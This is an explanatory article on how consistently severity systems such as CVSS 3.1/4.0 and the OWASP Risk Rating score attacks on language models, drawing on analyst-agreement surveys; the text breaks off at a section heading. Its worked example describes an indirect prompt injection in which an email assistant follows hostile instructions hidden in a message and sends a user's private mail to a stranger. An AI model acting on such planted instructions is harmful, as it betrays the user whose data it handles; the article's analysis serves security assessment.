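# How reliable are severity ratings such as CVSS and OWASP for new attacks on language models?

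## How severity scores are calculated and what makes them reliable

A severity score is a number or a band, such as "high", for how bad the consequences of a security flaw or attack could be. Security teams usually learn of more flaws than they can fix at once, and severity scores help them decide which to handle first. The best-known system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, maintains CVSS. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that publishes free security guidance, offers another method called the OWASP Risk Rating. Both began as ways to rate flaws in ordinary software, and analysts now apply them to attacks on large language models.

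Severity is narrower than risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and on the circumstances of the organization it would hit. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) points out that FIRST explicitly says CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. Many companies use the score as a risk rating anyway.

Attacks on language models take several forms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions into an application, and the model follows them instead of the operator's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in a document, email or web page that the model processes for someone else. Data poisoning adds corrupted examples to a model's training data so that the model misbehaves later. Model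 extraction uses many queries to copy a model or recover parts of it.

Existing systems for tracking software vulnerabilities cover some of these attacks. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for the flaw behind prompt injection, and GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 published vulnerabilities under it, the newest from October 2026. Jailbreaks fit less easily into existing systems. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that established scoring systems measure technical damage such as data breaches and outages, whereas a jailbreak changes a model's behavior and may cause neither.

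### The CVSS 3.1 formula

CVSS version 3.1 calculates a severity score from the values an analyst chooses for eight "base metrics". Every value except those for Scope carries a fixed weight.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
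| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if Scope is Changed, Low is 0.68 and High is 0.5) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged, Changed (selects the equations) |
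| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can corrupt information | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How much of the service the attacker can take away | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A text string known as the vector records the eight choices in abbreviated form. "AV:N/AC:L", for instance, means that the attack works across a network and has low complexity. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that readers can see how the score came about. The calculation then runs as follows:

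- Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, if Scope is Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact, if Scope is Changed = main term − correction, where the main term is 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) and the correction is 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score, if Scope is Unchanged = Impact + Exploitability
- Base score, if Scope is Changed = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

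The base score cannot exceed 10, and the analyst rounds it up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. A score of 0.0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

The zero rule can strongly affect how jailbreaks are scored. Suppose a jailbreak gets a public chatbot to write instructions for a crime. No protected data leaks, no stored data changes and the service stays up, so a strict reading gives None for all three impact metrics and a score of 0.0, however easy the attack is. An analyst who finds that score absurd can treat the model's output as information whose integrity was compromised. With the easiest possible attack and unchanged scope, Integrity Low gives 5.3 and Integrity High gives 7.5. The same jailbreak can therefore be rated None, Medium or High, depending on whether, and to what extent, "integrity" covers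 a model's behavior.

The weights in the CVSS formula come from expert judgment, not measurements of harm. Members of FIRST's CVSS group assigned metric values and severity bands to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its output roughly matched those bands. They accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a combination the group considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A gap of two or three tenths between two scores is therefore weak evidence that one flaw is worse than the other. The 2,592 possible base vectors also map to at most 101 scores, so quite different flaws often share a score. Wunder and colleagues relay a 2018 objection from Spring and others that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

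### One attack, four scores

A hypothetical case shows how much a severity score depends on how raters read the definitions. A company runs both an email service and a language-model assistant that can read a user's mailbox. A stranger sends the user a message containing hostile instructions. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant follows those instructions and sends private emails to the stranger. The attack works on about six messages in ten because the model's output varies from run to run. Four raters know these facts and agree on them.

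Rater A sets Attack Vector to Network, Attack Complexity to Low and Scope to Changed, and chooses None for both Privileges Required and User Interaction. The stranger attacks over the network and needs no account. Confidentiality is High because private mail leaks, while Integrity and Availability are None because nothing is altered or taken offline. ISS is therefore 0.56, Impact is 3.99 and Exploitability is 3.89. The sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08, is 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6.

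| Rater | Change of reading | Before rounding | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None: Scope Changed, no user interaction, low complexity | 8.51 | 8.6 | High |
| B | Scope becomes Unchanged | 7.48 | 7.5 | High |
| C | As B, and User Interaction becomes Required | 6.43 | 6.5 | Medium |
| D | As C, and Attack Complexity becomes High | 5.22 | 5.3 | Medium |

Each step has some basis in FIRST's wording. On Scope, Rater A treats the assistant as the flawed component and the mailbox as a separate component with its own access rules. Rater B counts them as one because one company's account system governs both. FIRST gives the example of a database that serves a single application and so belongs to that application's scope. A mailbox also serves other programs, so the example doesn't show which rater is right.

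The User Interaction score depends on whether the user's request for a summary counts as interaction. Rater A thinks it doesn't, because the user is going about normal business and never acts on the hostile message. Rater C scores it as Required because FIRST's definition includes participation by a "user-initiated process".

Under FIRST's definitions, Attack Complexity is Low when the attacker "can expect repeatable success" and High when nobody can carry out the attack at will. A success rate of six in ten fits neither description well. Rater A reasons that the stranger can write again, and if attempts are independent, three messages succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Rater D reasons that the stranger can't control the outcome of any one message. Of the three choices, this one changes the score the most. If Rater A had changed only Attack Complexity, the score would have dropped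 from 8.6 (High) to 6.8 (Medium).

The raters agree on every fact, yet their scores differ by 3.3 points. A team that fixes High findings this week and Medium findings next quarter would schedule the same leak for either date, depending on whose score it used. Wunder and colleagues found that analysts also scored User Interaction, Scope and Attack Vector inconsistently for common flaws in conventional software. With language models, Attack Complexity is hard to assign as well because the output varies.

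### What CVSS 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, and several of its changes affect the email case. The new specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), removes the Scope value, a confusing yes-or-no choice that had a large effect on the score. Analysts instead record confidentiality, integrity and availability losses twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent system" affected downstream. They must still decide whether the mailbox belongs to the assistant's system or lies downstream of it. FIRST advises treating a product that serves one purpose from the customer's point of view as a single system, which probably favors Rater B.

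User Interaction now has three values: None, Passive and Active. None means the same as before. Passive covers limited, involuntary involvement, such as visiting a website altered to display malicious content. Active covers deliberate steps, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning. A user who only asks for a summary of new mail fits Passive fairly well, so Raters A and C would have less reason to disagree.

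Version 4.0 also splits the old Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only the work of getting past built-in defenses, and FIRST states that the number of attempts does not affect it. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise from how a system runs. Its value is Present when, for example, the attacker must win a race between two operations and may need to launch the attack several times. Random variation in a model's output looks similar, so an analyst could defend choosing Present, but FIRST's examples do not include it. It is also unclear whether a model's training to refuse certain requests counts as a built-in defense. If it does, the complexity of every successful jailbreak would be High. FIRST's examples of such defenses are techniques like randomizing the layout of a program's memory.

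Many chatbots require a login, which a rater using version 3.1 might record as a low privilege requirement. FIRST now says that an account anyone can open for themselves generally does not count as a required privilege.

The new version also needs a different calculation, because the equations above depend on Scope. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the calculation now combines the base values with default values for two further groups of metrics, Threat and Environmental, and those defaults are set to the highest severity. A score of 7.5 therefore doesn't measure the same thing in versions 3.1 and 4.0.

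Base metrics describe a flaw in general. Both versions let the organization that uses the software adjust the base score, and version 4.0 puts more emphasis on doing so. Its Threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, which records whether attacks have been reported, only a proof of concept is public, or neither is known. If nobody fills it in, the score is calculated as if attacks were under way. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, only three to five percent of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits, so this default is too pessimistic for most flaws. Teams can also use the metric to re-score an attack as evidence comes in.

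Environmental metrics adjust the score to a particular installation. In one of the guide's examples, a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a network device drops from 9.3 to 8.7 when the device is behind a firewall. An organization whose email assistant can read mail but cannot send anything outside could make a similar adjustment. FIRST introduced labels that show which groups of metrics a score includes, from CVSS-B for base metrics alone to CVSS-BTE for base, threat and environmental metrics. Vendors and public databases typically supply only CVSS-B scores.

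The scoring accounts for harm to people only in a limited way. An analyst can record a predictable physical injury in the environmental metrics, but the base score has no metric for it. The base score also has no metric for the harm to a stranger whom someone defrauds with a jailbroken model's help.

FIRST appears not to have issued guidance on how to score flaws in AI systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System SIG*, the page of the group responsible for CVSS, mentions updates since 2023 to the user guide, FAQ and examples, and says the group is now improving the documentation and examples for version 4.0. Others have started writing their own rules. OWASP's AIVSS adds factors for AI agents to a CVSS score, and the developer Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*,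 reports a CVSS-style proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### The OWASP Risk Rating

OWASP's method covers both likelihood and impact, so it rates risk, although OWASP calls the result "overall risk severity". The analyst scores each of 16 factors, in four groups of four, from 0 to 9.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Threat agent | Skill level, motive, opportunity, size of the group |
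| Vulnerability | Ease of discovery, ease of exploit, awareness, intrusion detection |
| Technical impact | Loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability |
| Business impact | Financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance, privacy violation |

Each factor has a short list of options, each with a score. For intrusion detection, an application that actively detects the attack scores 1, one whose logs somebody reviews scores 3, one with unreviewed logs scores 8, and one with no logs scores 9. The likelihood is the average of the first eight factors. The analyst averages technical and business impact separately and uses business impact when there is good information about it. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. OWASP expresses risk as likelihood times impact, but the analyst finds it by looking up the likelihood and impact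 bands in a table, not by multiplying.

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

In OWASP's own worked example, the severity rating depends on which type of impact is used. Likelihood averages 4.375, which is medium, while technical impact averages 7.25 and business impact 2.25. The same flaw is rated High using technical impact and Low using business impact, and OWASP recommends the Low rating. An outside researcher who finds a prompt injection in a company's product will rarely know the business impact, so the researcher and the company can both follow the method faithfully and reach ratings two bands apart.

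Seven of the 16 numbers in OWASP's own example are not among the options it lists for those factors. Motive, for instance, has options worth 1, 4 and 9, but the example uses 2. Since the example departs from the listed options, analysts will probably do so too, and they will then differ on numbers that have no written definition.

Averaging reduces the effect of most disagreements between raters. If one analyst scores intrusion detection at 3 and another at 8, the gap changes overall likelihood by only about 0.6. Averaging also shrinks real differences between attacks, since an attack must be extreme on many factors at once to score far from the middle of the scale. Near a boundary, however, a trivial disagreement can change the rating. If one rater describes the attackers as advanced computer users (5) and another credits them with network and programming skills (6), the average can move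 from 5.875 to 6.0, which raises a high-impact finding from High to Critical.

Averaging in this way also treats the steps on each scale as equally large. The scales are ordinal, so their values have an order but no fixed distance between them. For example, the step from "loss of goodwill" (5) to "brand damage" (9) and the step from one person's data (3) to thousands of people's (7) both count as four points in the average, though nothing establishes that they are equal.

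OWASP's skill factor is especially awkward for language models. It gives more skilled attackers a higher number because they are considered more likely to succeed. Many jailbreaks need no technical skill, because anyone can copy the text. A rater who treats the general public as the attacker must therefore enter 1, which lowers the likelihood score of an attack that millions of people could carry out. OWASP does tell raters to assume the worst-case group, and other factors, such as group size, raise the score. The OWASP page now opens with a notice that the weighting of attackers' skill has long been debated, and it points readers to more established methods. OWASP also encourages organizations to add factors, change the numbers and set their own weights, which makes the method more useful inside one company but makes scores from different companies hard to compare.

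### DREAD, SSVC and the OWASP Top 10

DREAD is an older Microsoft scheme named after its five ratings: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The score is their average, which has the same weakness as other averages of ordinal ratings. An attack that rates 10 for damage and 2 for everything else scores 3.6, the same as one that rates 2 for damage and 4 for everything else, though a security team would hardly consider them equally urgent. Researchers still use DREAD to study AI attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied it to 56 such attacks, alongside CVSS, the OWASP method and SSVC.

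SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) gives an action, such as "immediate", instead of a numeric score. The analyst reaches it through a decision tree, with branches for matters such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how much control an attacker would gain and whether public safety is at stake. Two organizations may correctly reach different actions for the same flaw because the tree takes account of their roles. However, disagreement over a single branch can also change the result. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, recommends adding an SSVC analysis to its records where practical, to support decisions beyond CVSS. It also suggests that a language model could attempt the analysis.

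The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks categories of risk and does not score individual attacks, though it is sometimes cited as a scoring system. OWASP's older list for web applications shows how such a ranking is made. *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017) describes estimating the typical risk of each weakness in a typical application and ordering the categories accordingly. The ranking does not account for the details of a particular application or the effect on a particular business, and OWASP's *Top 10 2013 Note About Risks* (2013) warns readers that the list's purpose "is not to do this risk analysis for you". An injection that makes a shopping chatbot answer in rhyme and one that empties a mailbox both count as prompt injection, so the category's rank cannot show which is more severe.

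### Agreement, repeatability, discrimination and validity

"Reliable" can mean several things when people apply it to a score, and a scoring system can do well on one while failing another.

Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different raters give the same flaw the same rating. It is a goal of CVSS, whose scoring FIRST intends to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization". The simplest measure is the percentage of matching judgements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, uses such a measure to compare software vendors' CVSS values with its own. In one entry in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026), the vendor and NIST chose the same value for six of eight metrics but differed on Attack Complexity and on how much information the flaw exposed.

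Agreement percentages like these can mislead in two ways. First, some metrics affect the score more than others. Raters A and B in the email case match on seven of eight metrics, yet their scores differ by 1.1 points. Second, some matches happen by chance. Attack Complexity in version 3.1 has only two values, so two people who chose by tossing coins would agree half the time.

An agreement coefficient corrects for that luck by dividing the agreement that raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance, or (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, estimates the expected agreement from how often each rater uses each value.

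Suppose two raters sort 100 attacks into "high" and "not high" and agree on 86 of them. If each rater calls half the attacks high, they would agree on 50 by chance, and the coefficient is 0.36 / 0.50, or 0.72. If each rater instead calls 90 attacks high, they would agree on 82 by chance (81 where both say high and 1 where neither does). The coefficient then falls to 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22, although the raters still agree on 86. Correcting for chance matters for language-model attacks because raters may well put nearly all of them in the same band. Other coefficients handle more than two raters, or give partial credit when one rater says High and the other Critical.

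Repeatability is how consistently one rater gives the same flaw the same rating over time. It has to be tested separately from agreement between raters, since a rater can be perfectly consistent and still differ from everyone else. Wunder and colleagues tested it by asking 59 participants to rescore flaws they had scored nine months earlier. When the rater is a language model, the equivalent test is to ask it the same question again. Repeating the attack itself is a different test, because a change in the result may come from the target rather than the rater.

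Discrimination is how well a scale separates attacks that differ in seriousness. If a rule gave every attack 7.5, raters who followed it would agree perfectly, now and next year, but their scores would not help anyone decide what to fix first. An agreement coefficient would be undefined, because expected agreement would be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. Differences in scores must also correspond to differences in the attacks' seriousness, since even random scores can be widely spread.

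Validity is whether a score tracks what it claims to measure. It is the hardest of the four to test because the test needs an independent record of how bad an attack turned out to be. Records of real-world exploitation are one candidate, but they suit claims about likelihood better than claims about severity, since a flaw with terrible potential consequences may never attract an attacker. For jailbreaks, a more direct measure is capability gain, meaning what the attack gives its user beyond the tools already available. Agreement between raters cannot replace either measure. If every rater applied the CVSS 3.1 definitions strictly and scored every jailbreak of the crime-instructions type at 0.0, they would agree completely, even if some of the instructions were available through any search engine and others could not have been obtained elsewhere.

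## Surveys of analysts scoring the same flaws

Researchers have run the same exercise as in the email case, which had four hypothetical raters, with real analysts and flaws in ordinary software. In the most detailed survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score flaws from short written descriptions. The participants were unpaid volunteers who answered notices on mailing lists, Reddit and two news sites in the winter of 2020–21. At least half had used CVSS for five years or more.

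Before designing the survey, the researchers asked three experienced analysts, and then 18 more, which judgements cause the most argument. They chose to study Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, and picked common types of flaw that make those metrics hard to score. The results therefore show how much analysts disagree on these hard cases and can't be read as a disagreement rate for software flaws in general.

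Two groups, of 97 and 99 people, used CVSS version 3.1 to score eight flaws between them. Each person scored four, in random order. The researchers compared the answers with FIRST's published worked examples. Two of the flaws come directly from those examples, and the researchers inferred the right answers for four others from similar ones. They set no right answer for the remaining two, which are weaknesses that help an attacker but do no damage by themselves.

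### Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope

Two of the flaws, one in Google Chrome (which can open PDFs itself) and one in Adobe Acrobat, let a malicious PDF run an attacker's code on the victim's computer. An analyst could rate either attack Network, because the file comes from the internet, or Local, because the damage happens when a program on the computer opens the file. For Chrome, 70 analysts chose Network and 29 chose Local. For Acrobat, 39 chose Network, 59 chose Local and one chose Physical, according to the researchers' results file, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*.

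FIRST scores the Chrome flaw as Network and the Acrobat flaw as Local. In its user guide, FIRST tells analysts to choose Local when one component receives the hostile data over a network and passes it to another that has the flaw. Acrobat fits that description, since a browser or mail program usually fetches the file first. But in a separate document of examples, FIRST recommends Network when the victim could load the file either from the network or from a local disk, which is true of most PDFs.

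Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance in analysts' answers to the variance expected if they picked values at random. The coefficient was 0.33 for Chrome and 0.21 for Acrobat, and the researchers class both as poor.

The coefficient can be misleading for metrics with more than two values. A third flaw was in a banking app that didn't check servers' identity certificates, so an attacker who could intercept its traffic could pose as the bank. For Attack Vector, 66 analysts chose Network, 29 chose Adjacent (meaning the same local network) and four chose Local. The split resembles the one for Chrome, yet the coefficient is 0.75 ("moderate" agreement), the highest of any flaw on this metric, because Network and Adjacent are neighbors on the scale and Finn's method treats the gap between them as small. But in the CVSS formula,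 the weight for Adjacent is much closer to Local's than to Network's. Changing only this metric from Network to Adjacent lowers the banking flaw from 7.4 to 6.8, or from High to Medium. It is the only flaw where disagreement on Attack Vector can change the severity band. Acrobat, for example, scores 7.8 or 8.8 depending on the choice, both High.

For User Interaction, the survey used two forms of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website. In the reflected form, the attacker puts the code in a link and must persuade the victim to click it. In the stored form, the attacker saves the code on the website, and it runs for anyone who opens the page. FIRST rates both as Required, because even in the stored form the victim must visit the page. For the reflected flaw, 73 analysts chose Required and 24 chose None, giving an agreement coefficient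 of 0.25. For the stored flaw, the split was 57 to 40 and the coefficient was 0.02, so the analysts agreed barely more than if they had picked at random.

Similar disagreements still occur between organizations that score flaws professionally. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence* (2026) includes a flaw for which the security company Wordfence rated User Interaction as None, while NVD rated it as Required because the attack involved browsing, clicking a link or opening a file. The two matched on the other seven metrics.

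Scope produced the worst results, and one participant wrote that asking ten people about it gets you "10 coin tosses". The researchers examined it for the two PDF flaws, the two cross-site scripting flaws and an SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through a web page. For each flaw, between 61% and 65% of analysts chose Unchanged, and every coefficient was below 0.1. FIRST's answer is Changed for cross-site scripting and Unchanged for the other three, but the analysts' split hardly moved, so their answers carried almost no information about the flaw.

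Each analyst who scored the cross-site scripting and SQL flaws gave five answers that the researchers could mark as right or wrong, all of them choices between two values. The analysts got about 2.8 right, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

Analysts also disagreed on Attack Complexity, which was not a focus of the study. For Acrobat, 51 chose Low and 48 chose High. For Chrome, 56 of 99 chose High, although FIRST's answer is Low. Finn's formula gives a coefficient of about zero in both cases.

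### How the disagreements changed severity ratings

| Flaw | Published score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | 6.1 (Medium) | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 5.4 (Medium) | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 |
| SQL injection | 7.2 (High) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 |
| Web server reveals its version | 5.3 (Medium) | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 |
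| Malicious PDF, Acrobat | 7.8 (High) | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 |
| Malicious PDF, Chrome | 8.8 (High) | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 |
| Banking app | 7.4 (High) | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 |
| Login cookie lacks a protective setting | 6.1 (Medium) | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 |

The table shows how many analysts' scores fell in each severity band, next to the score that NVD or FIRST had published. The most common band matched the published one for seven of the eight flaws, but individual ratings were much less dependable. The chance that two analysts drawn at random from the same group put a flaw in the same band ranges from about 32% for the cookie flaw to 51% for the web server flaw.

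The three metrics the researchers focused on cannot explain all of this disagreement. For stored cross-site scripting, changing User Interaction to None raises the published score from 5.4 to 6.4, and changing Scope to Unchanged lowers it to 4.6. All three scores are Medium, yet half the analysts rated the flaw High or Critical. Much of the gap comes from the impact metrics. On Confidentiality, 46 analysts chose High, 42 chose Low and nine chose None, and the split on Integrity was similar. Raising both from Low to High increases the score from 5.4 to 8.7.

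Wunder and colleagues deliberately did not focus on the impact metrics, because analysts in the preliminary survey said they couldn't judge them without knowing more about the system. In the main survey, participants made the same complaint about impact in 67 comments, compared with three to nine for each of the metrics under study. The description of the stored flaw was only two sentences long. An analyst at work would usually know what data the software holds and might well have a colleague check the score, since 107 of the 196 participants said that other people always or often review their scores. Final scores therefore probably vary less at work than in the survey, though the survey cannot show how much less.

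The CVSS formula adds comparatively little error. In a 2022 draft, NIST tested how well the formula matches the expert opinion of its maintainers and found an average gap of 0.13 points. In the examples above, disagreement over a single metric changes the score by several times that amount.

Some analysts worked backwards from the score they wanted. The web server flaw only reveals which version of the software is running, which helps an attacker look up known weaknesses. One participant described the score as "forced to have Low score by arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector". Physical means that the attacker has to touch the machine, which is untrue of a web server reachable over the internet, but selecting it lowers the published score from 5.3 to 2.4. The final score may have been sensible, but the vector no longer recorded what the analyst believed about the attack and would mislead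 a reader who used it to choose a defense.

### The same analysts nine months later

In the fall of 2021, Wunder and colleagues invited 115 of the participants to take a second survey, and 59 did. Each person rescored two flaws from the first survey, with unchanged descriptions, and scored two unfamiliar ones that served as distractors.

| Flaw | Same band | Lower band | Higher band | Share who changed |
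|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server reveals its version | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Malicious PDF, Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Login cookie lacks a protective setting | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |

The paper's headline figure is that 68% of these analysts changed at least one of their two severity ratings. Individual ratings changed less often, 43% of the time overall and between 34% and 56% depending on the flaw. These lower figures are a better guide to how far to trust a single rating.

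Ratings went up about as often as they went down (27 times against 24), so the analysts had not become stricter or more lenient as a group. About 68% of people changed at least one rating, which is the share expected if each rating had changed independently at the rates in the table, so a few careless people don't explain the result.

Analysts agreed with their own earlier ratings more often than with each other, but not by a wide margin. For the Acrobat flaw, 56% gave the same severity band twice, while two different analysts in the first survey had about a 50% chance of matching. For stored cross-site scripting, the figures are 59% and 36%. The comparison is rough, since the analysts who returned for the second survey may have been more committed than the rest. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement between analysts arises because many individuals have no settled interpretation.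 A change of band can also be small, since a move from 6.9 to 7.0 counts the same as any other move from Medium to High.

### Experience, training and documentation

Wunder and colleagues tested whether more experienced analysts gave more right answers out of five. They used a regression, which estimates how each of several factors relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. Years of working with CVSS had no detectable effect, and neither did FIRST's training courses or analysts' own opinion of how well they knew the documentation.

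Analysts who consulted the official documentation while scoring tended to get better results. Better results were most strongly associated with correct answers to seven questions about the documentation, which many participants got wrong. For example, FIRST tells analysts to score the impact of a reasonable worst case, but 121 of the 196 participants said they usually score a realistic scenario. About 30% had never read the documentation.

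Together, the factors explained about 12% of the variation in accuracy, or 6.5% after a standard correction for the number of factors in the model, so most of the difference between better and worse analysts is unexplained. The documentation result is also only a correlation, and people who look things up may be more careful in other ways. The researchers chose factors partly by searching the data for relationships, which tends to make the chosen factors look stronger than they are.

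An earlier experiment found a greater benefit from experience. *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 information security students and 19 security professionals. After a short seminar on CVSS version 3, each participant had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws. The reference answers came from the FIRST group that maintains CVSS. The experiment left out Scope because even members of that group argued about it.

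Security knowledge clearly helped, as the security students and professionals made fewer errors than the computer science students on most metrics. On some metrics, though, every group was often wrong. Most errors were off by a single step, such as Low instead of High. Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy. In one example that Allodi and colleagues picked at random, a computer science student scored all seven metrics wrong and reported being confident in the answer.

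Professional experience improved accuracy less. The professionals, who had a median of six years in security, were more accurate than the security students only on User Interaction. Among the 13 professionals who gave details of their background, each additional year of experience cut the odds of an error by 14% on User Interaction and 20% on Privileges Required. Experience made no reliable difference to the other five metrics, but knowledge of attack techniques helped with Attack Vector and Attack Complexity.

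The two studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Wunder and colleagues cite the earlier work as finding that accuracy rises with experience, but that finding covers only two metrics and 13 people. Their own regression would have struggled to detect the same effect, because it left out Privileges Required and counted User Interaction answers from only one of the two groups. The studies also measured experience differently, one as years in security and the other as years of using CVSS. Neither study supports the idea that hiring senior analysts is enough to make an organization's scores consistent.

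*An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Holm and Afridi, 2015) reports a larger survey of 384 participants, using the older version 2. Each participant scored three fixed flaws and seven drawn at random from NVD. Wunder and colleagues report that 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from NVD's. The random selection makes this a better guide to everyday flaws than a survey built around known problems. But the result measures agreement with NVD, which can itself be wrong, rather than agreement among the participants. Holm and Afridi also suggested that CVSS should record the scope of a flaw. Version 3.0 introduced a Scope metric, and analysts later agreed less on it than on any other metric.

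### Evidence on version 4.0 and on scoring within organizations

Version 4.0 removed Scope and gave User Interaction three values, so the results for version 3.1 may not apply to it. The laboratory that ran the 196-person survey, at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Germany, invited analysts to take a 30-minute survey to check this (*Survey on consistency of CVSSv4*, 2024). That survey ran until early June 2024, but the laboratory does not appear to have published the results as of December 2026. Its summary page, *Consistency of CVSS*, covers only version 3.1. It is unclear whether the new definitions have improved agreement.

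Some evidence suggests that a single organization can score consistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined NVD entries with identical descriptions and checked whether the organization that issued them had given them the same version 3.1 scores. Oracle, which had many such entries, rarely scored them differently. Organizations with few entries provided too little data for a firm conclusion. Companies often reuse the wording and the score for a family of similar flaws, so a low rate of disagreement may reflect an internal rule more than careful judgement. Such a rule would still help with the problem found in the nine-month follow-up, but it wouldn't help two companies with different rules agree.

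### Parallels with indirect prompt injection

None of these surveys included an attack on a language model, so we can only infer what their results mean for such attacks. The closest parallels are with indirect prompt injection.

A hostile document that an assistant reads raises the same Attack Vector question as a malicious PDF. If the assistant fetches a web page itself, it resembles Chrome, and Network seems right. If the user downloads a file and gives it to the assistant, it looks more like Acrobat, and FIRST's guide points to Local. The email assistant falls in between, because a mail server receives the message and the assistant reads it afterwards. All four hypothetical raters chose Network, but a fifth could cite the guide and choose Local. Choosing Local would lower Rater A's score from 8.6 to 7.1 if nothing else changed. Combined with Rater D's other choices, it would give 4.7,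 which would widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same leak from 3.3 to 3.9 points.

The wording of a report could affect how analysts score a flaw. One flaw in the experiment by Allodi and colleagues involved a Java component that mishandled image files. The description mentioned "remote attackers", and many students chose Network, although the reference answer was Local because the component had to load the file on the victim's machine. Reports of prompt injection could easily use the same phrase, since the attacker is nearly always remote.

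A stored message that takes effect when a user asks an ordinary question resembles stored cross-site scripting, because the attacker plants something in advance and the victim triggers it by using the product normally. FIRST scores User Interaction for cross-site scripting as Required, which would support Rater C, who scored the request for a summary the same way. But 40 of 97 working analysts disagreed with FIRST's score for a flaw they knew well, and there is little reason to expect more agreement about a newer one. If the assistant processes incoming mail automatically, the comparison fails and None is the natural choice, because nobody has to ask anything.

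Attack Complexity may be even harder to score. Analysts split almost evenly on the two PDF flaws, even though neither description mentioned that the attack might work only some of the time. With a language model, they would also have to decide how to score an attack that succeeds in six out of ten attempts.

The web server flaw is comparable to a jailbreak. Under FIRST's rules, a weakness that does no damage should be rated None, but only nine of 97 analysts gave the flaw that rating. Another analyst objected that a score of 0 would misrepresent its severity. Analysts may have the same objection to a jailbreak that scores 0.0 on a strict reading of the rules, and may look for a metric that produces a more believable number.

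## Experiments with language models as raters

Mansour Bahar and Wazan used language models instead of human analysts to score 56 attacks on language models. How much to trust their results depends partly on how well models score ordinary software flaws. Several groups of researchers have tested this on flaws that already had published scores.

### Scoring 31,000 ordinary flaws

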